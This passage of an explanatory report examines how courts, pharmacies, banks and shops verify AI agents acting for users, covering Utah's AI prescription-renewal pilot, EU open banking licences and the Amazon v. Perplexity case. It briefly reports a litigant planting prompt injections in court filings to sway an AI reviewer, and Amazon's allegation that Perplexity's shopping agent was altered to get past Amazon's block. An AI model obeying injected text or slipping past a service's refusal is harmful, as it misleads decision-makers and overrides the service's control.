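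No American court appears to have adopted a rule in 2025 or 2026 on whether an AI agent may hold a filing login. The closest guidance concerns third-party services in general. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon (2026) warned lawyers that sharing credentials for PACER, the courts' public records system, could expose restricted information. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Illinois warns more firmly, in *Preventing third-party services' access to restricted information in CM/ECF*, that sharing these credentials gives the service access to sealed documents "in violation of court order". The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Rhode Island applies the same warning to filing credentials in *Third-Party Services and Access to Case Information and Documents in ECF*. None of these notices mentions AI, but a hosted agent with a lawyer's login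 creates the same risk.

Other recent rules deal with what AI writes. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) announced an order on AI in court papers, with a form for disclosing and certifying its use. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges now require filers to independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence. A court could use such rules to punish the lawyer for the invented case, but the rules don't help the court identify who submitted the motion.

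More guidance may come from the legal profession than from the federal courts. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do work that requires a lawyer's own judgment. A final vote is likely in the spring. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal officials are close to shelving their own AI rules.

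Courts can at least withdraw a person's access to electronic filing. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge barred a man who was representing himself from filing electronically because his documents contained prompt injections, as Mealey's (2026) reports in *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections*. One was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule. The federal proposal would let people without lawyers file electronically by default but allow a court to revoke a particular person's access. It could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. Some of these people will probably ask agents to file for them, so courts should copy the prescribing rules before then, by showing the filer the final document and asking for the second factor when they do.

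### Checking for suspended licences

A doctor may lose their licence days after passing every identity check. The prescribing rules require the practice to remove the doctor's signing permission on the day it discovers that their DEA registration has expired or been suspended, but don't specify how often the practice must check. A practice that checks every 30 days takes 15 days on average to discover a suspension, while one that checks nightly takes half a day.

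The pharmacy can also check the prescriber's credentials itself. State medical boards publish registers of licences and disciplinary action, and the DEA lets pharmacies validate a prescriber's registration. The pharmacy needs both sources because a state board may act before the DEA does. It should search by licence number, since doctors can share a name, and read what the licence permits, since some professionals are allowed to prescribe only certain drugs. The pharmacy can use a register to confirm that a number belongs to a doctor in good standing, but not that the doctor is the one using it.

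If the doctor presents a digital credential, the licensing board can publish a status list, which is a string of ones and zeros with one position for each credential. The credential includes its position in the list, and the pharmacy checks whether that position is marked valid or withdrawn. A list for a million licences takes up only 125 kilobytes, so the pharmacy can download all of it without revealing which doctor it is checking.

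| How the pharmacy learns of a suspension | Longest delay once the register changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the register for each prescription | Almost none | The pharmacy has to wait if the register is offline |
| Downloads a status list every hour | About one hour | The board must publish the list |
| Accepts only credentials issued in the past 24 hours | 24 hours | The doctor's device must fetch a new credential every day |
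| Copies the register every night | 24 hours | A prescription in the afternoon relies on the previous night's data |

For a controlled drug, the pharmacy should query the register each time and hold the prescription if it gets no answer. If the board takes a week to record a suspension, the pharmacy won't see it during that week, however often it queries the register.

### Proving an age or a licence without showing the rest

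The same pharmacy may sell cough medicine containing dextromethorphan, which many American states don't let shops sell to anyone under 18. Asking for a date of birth doesn't verify the customer's age, because an agent can type any date. A photo of a driving licence is better evidence, but it also reveals the customer's name, address and exact birthday, and an agent can upload a photo of someone else's licence.

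A digital credential with selective disclosure lets the customer prove one fact. The usual method relies on digests:

1. The issuer, such as the authority that grants driving licences, writes each fact on a separate line with a long random string, for example `["Qx7mR2...", "age_over_18", true]`.
2. It computes a digest of each line and signs the list of digests, together with a public key from the customer's phone.
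3. At checkout, the pharmacy asks for `age_over_18` and sends a number that it will use only once.
4. The customer agrees in the wallet app, which holds the credential. The app sends the signed list and that one line, and signs the pharmacy's number with the phone's private key.
5. The pharmacy computes the digest of the line, finds it in the list and checks both signatures.

The pharmacy now knows that the issuer confirmed the phone's owner is over 18. It also holds digests of the name and birthday but can't reverse them. Without the random strings, it could find the birthday by computing a digest for each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and seeing which one matched.

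A doctor could use the same method to show a licence number and authority to prescribe without revealing a home address. The privacy gain is smaller than in the cough medicine example because a controlled-drug prescription has to name the doctor anyway.

A customer who uses selective disclosure can still be traced. The issuer's signature is the same each time the credential is shown, so two shops that compare records can tell they served the same person. To prevent this, a wallet can carry a batch of credentials and use each one once, but an issuer that kept copies could still help the shops link them to the same customer.

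An agent can pass the pharmacy's request to the wallet, but it can't answer alone if the wallet requires the owner's consent and protects its key. The pharmacy should ask for a fresh proof with each restricted order. If it only marked the account as "over 18", a teenager could later ask a parent's agent to order the medicine. Even a fresh proof applies to the owner of the phone and not the person who will take the medicine, so the courier may need to check the recipient's age at the door.

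### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The largest plan for such credentials is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that each member state must offer to its residents. According to Travel Extra's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, people will be able to selectively share documents such as driving licences and qualifications. A European pharmacy could eventually use the wallet to check a customer's age or a doctor's right to prescribe.

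The deadline for launching the wallets is December 24, 2026, less than three weeks away, and some countries will probably miss it. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that no country had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. Namirial, which sells digital identity services, rates three of the 27 countries as almost certain to be on time, five as very likely, eight as likely, seven as possible and four as unlikely. Latvia plans to launch this month, but according to VARAM, the ministry responsible, its first version will offer only identification and electronic signatures. A pharmacy in Riga could then use it to confirm a doctor's identity, but might still have to check the doctor's licence in a register.

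The Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* explains that people can keep using an ID card or Mobile ID instead, and that only services in certain categories will have to accept the wallet. For years, therefore, the pharmacy will need another way to check customers. GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* reports that the privacy groups EDRi and epicenter.works also object to the draft rules, arguing that they add compulsory facial biometrics and weaken the promise that nobody can trace a wallet's use.

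### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

So far, the agent has always worked for a licensed person, but Utah is testing whether the AI itself can make the decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) announced the first American programme in which an AI system can legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals. The system, built by the health technology company Doctronic, operates under a temporary agreement that relaxes state rules. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* describes the agreement as a 12-month demonstration.

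The AI system in Utah's pilot can renew a licensed provider's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It can't start a new treatment. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression are eligible. The pilot excludes high-risk medicines and sends uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Doctors must review the system's output for the first 250 patients.

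Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes how a patient renews a prescription. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, enters the medicine, chooses a pharmacy in the state, uploads an ID and a selfie, and pays $4. The patient's own agent could complete most of these steps. Only the selfie calls for the patient to be present, but a stored or generated picture might pass unless the check can recognise a live face.

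In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, doctors would therefore accept about 66 recommended renewals and object to six or seven. Doctors were still reviewing the decisions at that stage, so these figures don't show how the system performs alone.

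The 91% is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though Utah has begun an independent review. Doctors also disagree with one another, so the system did about as well as a doctor if a second doctor would have objected to 9% of the first doctor's renewals, but much worse if the second doctor would have objected to only 2%. It also matters whether the objections concerned a missing blood test or a dangerous combination of drugs. A better study would give the same cases to independent doctors who didn't know whether a person or the AI had made the recommendation, and then follow the patients.

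Supporters argue that renewals are mostly routine and that patients suffer when they run out of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the pilot is expected to reduce clinicians' workload, avoid gaps in treatment and widen access. The *JAMA Health Forum* article says that shortages of providers and high costs can keep patients from getting renewals. Doctronic also cites its own 2025 study of urgent-care cases, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99% of the time (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). That study tested a different task, so the five-month results are more relevant.

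Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians responsible for medical licensing in Utah say the state's AI prescribing pilot took them by surprise. The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office in April amid safety concerns, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The board has a strong case for a role in the pilot, because it normally decides who may practise and investigates those who practise badly. If the AI office relaxes the rules for an AI system, patients need to know who will approve the system and investigate its mistakes.

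A related dispute is whether the pilot should require access to the health record from a patient's regular provider. Some blood-pressure drugs become riskier when a patient's kidneys fail, and a patient may not mention a recent test result or understand what it means. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits of requiring the record with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair, since a doctor on a video call may not have the record either. But a flaw in a shared system can affect everyone who uses it, rather than only one doctor's patients.

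### The bill to let AI systems prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would go much further than renewals. David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced it in January 2025. The purpose of U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) is to clarify that AI can qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. According to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, an AI system could prescribe only if state law authorises it to and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised it. The House sent the bill to a committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

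The case for the bill is that two public authorities would have to accept a system before it could prescribe, and that states could choose whether to take part. However, according to an article on the website of the bill's sponsor, Rep. David Schweikert, the very short text doesn't specify which drugs, conditions or clinical settings it would cover. The states and the FDA would have to set those limits, and a pharmacy that serves several states might have to apply different limits in each.

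Neither Utah's agreement nor the bill would let an AI system sign the zolpidem prescription. The DEA's rules require a registered practitioner to complete the two-factor check. Utah can't waive those federal rules, and the bill amends a different law.

| What the pharmacy has to verify | Doctor signs a draft from an agent | Utah pilot | Healthy Technology Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is prescribing | The doctor | Doctronic's system, with a doctor's review for the first 250 patients | The AI system |
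| Whether the authority is valid today | State licence and, for controlled drugs, DEA registration | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | The state's authorisation and the FDA's |
| Whether it covers this act | The limits of the doctor's licence | A renewal of an eligible drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, for a patient in Utah | Limits that the state and the FDA would have to set |
| Who approved this prescription | The doctor, with a signature | The reviewing doctor, or the system once reviews end | The system |

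To check an AI prescriber automatically, a pharmacy would need a public register much like the one for doctors. Each entry could list the system's verification key, the drugs and states it covers, and whether it is still authorized. It should also name the approved version, because an update can change how a system prescribes. Regulators could then suspend a faulty version for every patient at once. The pharmacy would need to arrange beforehand for a human prescriber to take over, or thousands of patients could be unable to renew their medicines on the same day.

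## Checking the licences of software operators in open banking

European banks already check that a regulator has licensed the companies whose software connects to them. Under a system called open banking, a customer can let another company's software read their bank account or start a payment from it. If the company is licensed, the bank usually has to give the software access, even if the company is a competitor.

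### From shared passwords to licences

Before open banking, companies relied on screen scraping. A customer gave a company their online-banking password, and the company's software logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the page. Some companies also made payments this way, such as Germany's Sofort, which logged in to a shopper's bank account and transferred money to the shop. The bank couldn't tell the software from the customer, just as a pharmacy can't tell an agent from the patient who gave it a password.

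Many banks responded by forbidding customers to share their passwords, which protected accounts but also shielded the banks from competition. In 2016, Germany's competition authority found the German banks' terms unlawful because they kept out payment companies such as Sofort.

The EU's PSD2 directive created two licensed roles in open banking. An account information provider only reads accounts, and must register with a national regulator and carry liability insurance. A payment initiation provider asks the bank to make a transfer, and needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in capital. Neither needs a contract with the bank. The detailed security rules took effect in September 2019.

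### One request from a licensed company

Suppose the patient banks in Germany and wants to use a budgeting agent from a French company, Exemple Budget.

1. Exemple Budget registers with the French regulator, the ACPR, which adds it to a public register.
2. An approved certificate company checks the registration and issues a certificate, a signed file that connects Exemple Budget's public key with its registration number and permitted roles.
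3. Exemple Budget's server connects to the bank's programming interface and presents the certificate. The bank checks who issued it, whether it has expired or been revoked, and whether it covers reading accounts. The bank may also look the company up in the register.
4. The patient's browser opens the bank's own login page. The patient logs in with two proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, and agrees to share the current account. Exemple Budget never sees the password.
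5. The bank gives Exemple Budget an access token for that account. The agent can now read the balance and transactions up to four times a day without the patient being present. After 180 days, the patient has to log in at the bank again.

The main fields of the certificate might look like this:

```
organization:      Exemple Budget SAS
registration no.:  PSDFR-ACPR-12345
role:              PSP_AI   (account information)
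valid until:       2027-08-05
```

If the agent tried to send a transfer, the bank would refuse, because that requires the role PSP_PI.

The certificate in step 3 secures the connection but gives the bank little evidence to use later. A provider can use a second type of certificate to seal each message. The European Banking Authority (EBA) describes the seal as strong evidence of who sent the data, which the bank can show to others. The seal would help the bank if Exemple Budget later denied making a request.

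Neither certificate shows whether the French company may offer its service in Germany. Finextra's *TPP identification challenge for ASPSP under PSD2* quotes an April 2019 answer in which the EBA said that banks have no legal duty to check this.

### What the bank may refuse

Under PSD2, a bank can deny a licensed provider access only if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. The EU has now agreed a replacement regulation with more detailed limits. According to the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), fraud prevention and data protection can justify a restriction in a particular case but not a blanket ban.

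| Request to the bank | May the bank refuse? |
|---|---|
| An unlicensed company logs in with the customer's password | Yes |
| A company licensed only to read accounts tries to start a payment | Yes |
| A licensed company asks for an account the customer didn't agree to share | Yes |
| The bank has evidence that this particular payment is fraudulent | Yes |
| The bank considers all payment initiation providers too risky | No |
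| The company has no contract with the bank and won't pay for basic access | No |
| The company helps customers move their savings to a rival | No |

A bank can also discourage customers without openly refusing anyone, for example by making them type in a long account number or log in twice when once would do. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* lists both among the obstacles that the new regulation will prohibit. The bank's interface must also work at least as well as its website, so one that keeps breaking down won't satisfy the law.

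### When the licence ends before the certificate

Suppose the French regulator withdraws Exemple Budget's registration at 9 a.m. on Monday and updates its register the same day. Exemple Budget's certificate doesn't expire for another eight months. The regulator emails the certificate company, which revokes the certificate at 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

A bank that checks only the certificate will accept Exemple Budget's requests for those 48 hours, so the company can read each customer's account up to eight more times. A bank that also copies the register every midnight will stop accepting the requests after 15 hours.

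The law gives banks little reason to make the second check. The EBA answered in 2019 that banks could rely on the certificate to identify a provider and didn't have to do more. A contributor to Finextra replies that the bank guards the customer's data and so must keep out companies that have lost their licences. The contributor also warns that an extra check could itself count as a prohibited obstacle if it delays customers. A nightly copy of the register avoids the conflict, since looking up a company in the copy takes milliseconds.

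Regulators' email requests to revoke certificates are another weak point. The EBA recommends that national authorities make these requests when they withdraw a licence, but each authority has to do this itself. In the EBA's *List of email addresses of the national competent authorities* (2022), the entries for Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Denmark had no address for such requests.

A company can also lose its certificate while its licence is still valid. When the UK left the EU, Open Banking (2021), the body that runs the British standard, told UK providers that their EU certificates would be revoked at midnight on December 31, 2020. The companies still held British licences, so the UK regulator changed its rules to let banks accept other certificates.

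Routine certificate renewals cause similar problems on a smaller scale. Finextra's *eIDAS certificates renewal issues and how to overcome them* describes one issuer that revoked a provider's old certificate 24 hours after issuing a new one. The provider's customers lost their consents at every connected bank. In another case, a group of banks accepted a new certificate for two weeks and then began rejecting it. A service that checks agents' keys or licences should therefore accept both the old and new credentials for a while after a renewal, and attach the user's consent to the company instead of to one certificate.

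### How many people use it

The best figures come from the UK, where Open Banking reported about 15 million users in July 2025, seven and a half years after the largest banks began opening their interfaces. This shows that a licence check can work on a large scale, although the UK also required its largest banks to build to a common standard, which PSD2 didn't.

The EU can't effectively measure how many people use its version of open banking, because of what the Council's text calls a "data gap". The text also says that licensed providers still face many unjustified obstacles, which they regularly report to regulators. Banks have had a duty to admit these providers for years, so the duty alone hasn't been enough. Someone also has to test the interfaces and penalise banks that obstruct access. Under the new regulation, national authorities will monitor the market, and banks will publish quarterly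 figures comparing their interface for providers with the one their customers use.

### The EU's replacement rules

Under the new rules, a directive called PSD3 covers licensing, and the Payment Services Regulation covers access to accounts. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 on May 5, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected it to start applying in the first half of 2028. As of December 2026, banks are therefore still working under PSD2.

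Under PSD2, a provider that identifies itself can sometimes use the bank's ordinary website if the programming interface fails. The new regulation makes the programming interface the normal route. A bank may offer other routes, but neither licensed providers nor "other unregulated entities" can demand them. Screen scraping without identification should "never be performed".

Customers will get a dashboard at their bank that shows which companies can read their accounts, what data each receives and why. They can withdraw access there, and the bank must promptly tell the company. The bank may not use the dashboard to talk customers out of using a competitor. The patient could cut off Exemple Budget's access without finding a setting in the company's app.

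Another change would help against a hijacked agent. By default, an online request to raise a spending limit will take effect after four hours, which gives the customer some time to notice if they didn't make it.

Basic access will stay free, but banks can charge for "premium" services, such as scheduling future payments of varying amounts. This could matter for agents, since an agent that pays a different grocery bill each week needs permission to make such payments.

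### The American dispute over fees and representatives

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement it. The rule required banks to share data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. These companies didn't need a licence like the European one, but they had to give customers certain disclosures and accept limits on how they handled the data.

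Banks sued the same day. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency had reconsidered it. The order also halted the compliance deadlines, the first of which was June 30, 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*. An appeals court paused the case in March 2026, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026).

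The CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review in August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). It was still under review in October, and the usual 90-day review period ended in early November (Bloom Credit, *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*, 2026). Once the proposal is published, the public will have time to comment before the CFPB can make it final. The 2024 rule has not been repealed, but for now the CFPB can't enforce it.

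The most prominent dispute is about fees. Banks argue that secure interfaces are expensive and that the law doesn't forbid them from recovering the cost. The Financial Technology Association, which represents companies that use the data, replies in American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* that customers have a right to share their data without paying. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) describes a compromise the CFPB was considering, in which banks could charge after a set number of free requests.

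Operators of agents would pay more under such a fee than operators of older apps. Suppose a bank allows 30 free requests per customer each month and charges half a cent for each additional request. The operator of a budgeting app that updates once a day would pay nothing in a 30-day month. An agent that checks the balance every hour would make 720 requests, so its operator would pay $3.45 per customer. Operators could respond by checking less often, which would also reduce the load on the bank. But a bank could set the fee high enough to drive out a competitor, so a regulator would have to limit fees to roughly the bank's costs.

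The other dispute, over who can represent a consumer, matters even more for agents. Section 1033 defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. Those words refer to people and companies, so the question for AI is whether the AI's operator qualifies. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (August 2025) asked for comments on who can serve as a representative. Two months later, according to PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*, the Kentucky judge took the view that the law covers only someone like a fiduciary, who has a legal duty to put the client's interests first.

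If the CFPB adopts the judge's view, an operator would probably have to accept a fiduciary duty before it could demand access. This would protect a patient whose agent earns a commission for recommending a particular savings account. But it would also exclude many companies that people already use, since ordinary budgeting apps don't promise to act as fiduciaries.

Without an enforceable rule, American banks mostly decide for themselves whom to admit, which is why several could shut agents out of customers' accounts this autumn. Screen scraping also continues. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that in November 2025 Wells Fargo and PNC told Trustly, which collects account data for other companies, to stop the practice. Two bills introduced in New York in March would restore part of the federal rule, banning access fees and imposing penalties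 of up to $10,000 per violation, but both were still in committee in October.

### Using the model for AI agents

Under the existing system, an operator that wants its agent to read European bank accounts can get a licence or work through a company that has one. During the introduction of PSD2, some participants in an EBA working group thought that if a technical company connects for a licensed provider, the bank has to check only the provider named in the certificate. PSD2 makes the licensed provider liable for the work it hands to others, so the provider has a strong reason to check the agent carefully.

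The bank learns less about the agent itself, because the licensed provider's certificate doesn't show whether a person, a simple program or a language model initiated the request. Like an operator's signature, the licence doesn't protect against prompt injection. The provider's role limits the damage, since an agent that can only read accounts can't send money. If hijacked, though, that agent could still leak the account history.

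The licensing system is a poor fit for agents that run on a customer's own computer. Suppose the patient logs in to the bank and asks an agent in the browser to add up last month's pharmacy bills. The agent reads the same page as a screen scraper would, but if it runs entirely on the patient's laptop, its maker may never receive the data and may not be providing a regulated service. PSD2 was written with companies in mind, and when someone runs an open-source agent at home, there is no obvious company to license. It isn't settled how the rules apply to software that a customer runs alone.

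Other services lack most of what the bank relies on. If the pharmacy wanted to admit only licensed shopping agents, it would have no regulator that licenses them, no public register and no certificate that lists their roles. It could define its own roles, such as "read orders" and "place orders", and combine access tokens with a list of operators it has checked. But a private list doesn't come with inspections, compulsory insurance or a public authority that can shut down a dishonest operator everywhere at once.

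Roles are also harder to define outside banking. Almost everything a budgeting or payment company does at a bank is either reading an account or starting a payment. A general agent may compare products, dispute a bill and apply for a visa on the same day. A licence covering all three would mean very little, and separate licences for each could take years to get.

Disputes are easier to resolve in open banking than in shopping by AI agents. Under the new EU regulation, customers can always ask their own bank for a refund, even if a payment initiation provider was involved. The bank and the provider then settle who was at fault. Someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong item has no equivalent right.

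### Whether services should have to admit agents

The main argument for extending the duty is that a service can have a commercial reason to refuse an agent that its customer wants. The German banks' terms did protect passwords, as the banks said, but they also kept out a cheaper way to pay. The American banks that block agents today may have similarly mixed motives. A legal duty makes the service produce evidence for each refusal. It also helps small operators, which, unlike Meta, can't negotiate with thousands of services.

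In the United States, federal rules require certified health record systems to offer a standard interface that patients can use with an app of their choice, even though the app needs no licence. This makes new apps easier to launch, but patients must judge for themselves whether an app will look after their records.

The main argument against the duty is that it makes a service bear costs and risks for companies it didn't choose. The Consumer Bankers Association objected to the 2024 rule partly because of its security risks. A large bank can afford to build and defend a separate interface, but a pharmacy with two shops may not be able to. Even the EU's new regulation lets regulators exempt very small payment companies. A licensing system could also favour large operators, which can most easily afford the capital, insurance and lawyers.

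The case for a duty is strongest when the service holds something that belongs to the user and is hard to move elsewhere, such as money in an account or a medical record. It is much weaker for Yelp's reviews or a newspaper's articles, which the company pays to produce and needs to sell. The pharmacy falls between the two. It would be reasonable to require it to let a patient's agent read the patient's order history, at least if the pharmacy is large and the operator is accountable to a regulator. There is less reason to make it accept orders from every agent, since the patient can buy vitamins from another shop.

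## What the law adds when an agent ignores a refusal

Unless a law such as PSD2 gives the operator a right of access, the pharmacy can usually refuse any agent. But the operator can then disguise the agent as an ordinary browser, leaving the pharmacy to improve its detector or go to court. Amazon has tried both against the AI company Perplexity, and their dispute has become the main American test of whether hacking laws apply to a shopping agent that acts with the customer's permission.

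### Whom a service can sue

American law offers the pharmacy five main claims.

| Claim | What the service has to prove | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised computer access | Someone intentionally entered its computer without authorisation and obtained information, and it lost at least $5,000 in a year | Whoever entered, which could be the user or the operator |
| Breach of contract | Someone agreed to its terms and broke them | The user, and the operator if it agreed too |
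| Interference with contract | Someone knew about the terms and deliberately caused users to break them | Usually the operator |
| Trespass to chattels, meaning interference with property other than land | The requests impaired its computers | Whoever sent the requests |
| Circumvention | Someone got around a technical barrier that protects a copyrighted work, or supplied a tool for doing so | The user for getting around it, the operator for supplying the tool |

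The main federal law on unauthorised access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect government and financial computers from hackers, but the law now covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can enforce it, and a company can sue under it after suffering a loss of at least $5,000. California has a similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which also applies to a person who causes someone else's computer to be accessed without permission.

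The CFAA is of little use for the pharmacy's product pages. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that the CFAA probably doesn't cover automated reading of pages that anyone can open without logging in. The order history, however, is behind a password. The patient has given the agent permission to access it but the pharmacy has refused, so a court has to decide whether the patient's permission is enough.

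Trespass claims depend on how much strain the requests cause. In 2000, eBay won a court order against Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site that sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. Three years later, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or slowed the company's computers. An agent that opens 20 pages and buys some vitamins is much closer to the Intel case.

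### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store in early August and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the Assistant. Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet to get past the block. His letter, dated Friday, October 31, gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday to comply.

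Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4 under the CFAA and the CDAFA. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes the suit as Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over shopping agents. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon says it made a "straightforward" request for Perplexity to be open about its agent and to respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does inside customers' accounts.

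### What the Assistant does on Amazon's website

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the system works. If a customer asks the Assistant to buy vitamin D, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Comet, running on the customer's own computer, requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
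3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and Comet sends Amazon the next request from the customer's computer.

Amazon therefore receives every request from the customer's machine, although Perplexity's servers chose the click that produced it.

The companies also disagree about Comet's user-agent string. Amazon says the string falsely identified Comet as Google Chrome, but a browser built on Chromium may need a Chrome-like string for pages to display properly. Amazon wanted a string that showed when a customer had switched on the Assistant. Such a string would also have let Amazon block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to send one. They still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first successful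 block.

### The order that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using its agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's website, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026).

Chesney had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call, but in her written order she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also found that Amazon had easily passed the $5,000 threshold, since its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that if a website prohibits agents, an operator may break the law by continuing,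 even with the user's consent.

Chesney delayed her order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause on March 17, the day the ban was due to start. By then, seven months after Amazon first blocked Comet, no court order had kept the Assistant out.

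At the appeal hearing in June, a judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a decades-old law (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

### Why the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the three judges cancelled the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element of its claim, that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. They therefore didn't decide whether any access was authorised, which had been the central question in the lower court.

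Smith starts from the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder, and then considers who did the entering. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court's view that only the browser communicates with the website's server and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges took the clearest version of this description from a brief supporting Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined.

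Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the court read this word to mean a person. That includes a company but not software, which is only a tool, so the Assistant itself couldn't be the one who entered. The court still had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. It decided that the customer had done so, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity didn't gain entry by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

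The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in a civil case like this one because the same words also define a crime. The judges also reasoned that if Amazon was right that Perplexity was breaking into its computers, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of conspiracy or of helping to commit the crime. They doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to criminal liability.

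Amazon's best reply is that Perplexity's servers select what to click, whereas in Chrome the customer does. Someone who guides a burglar through a building by radio never goes inside either, but most people would hold that person responsible for the break-in. Here, though, the customer has an account and asked for the help, so the court's view is reasonable for an ordinary purchase. It is less reasonable if the operator's software starts doing things the customer never requested.

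The court's treatment of the California law is less convincing. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and also covers people who cause access by others. Perplexity's instructions arguably do that. The judges accepted that Amazon might be right about the broader definition but still held, in only one paragraph, that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the website.

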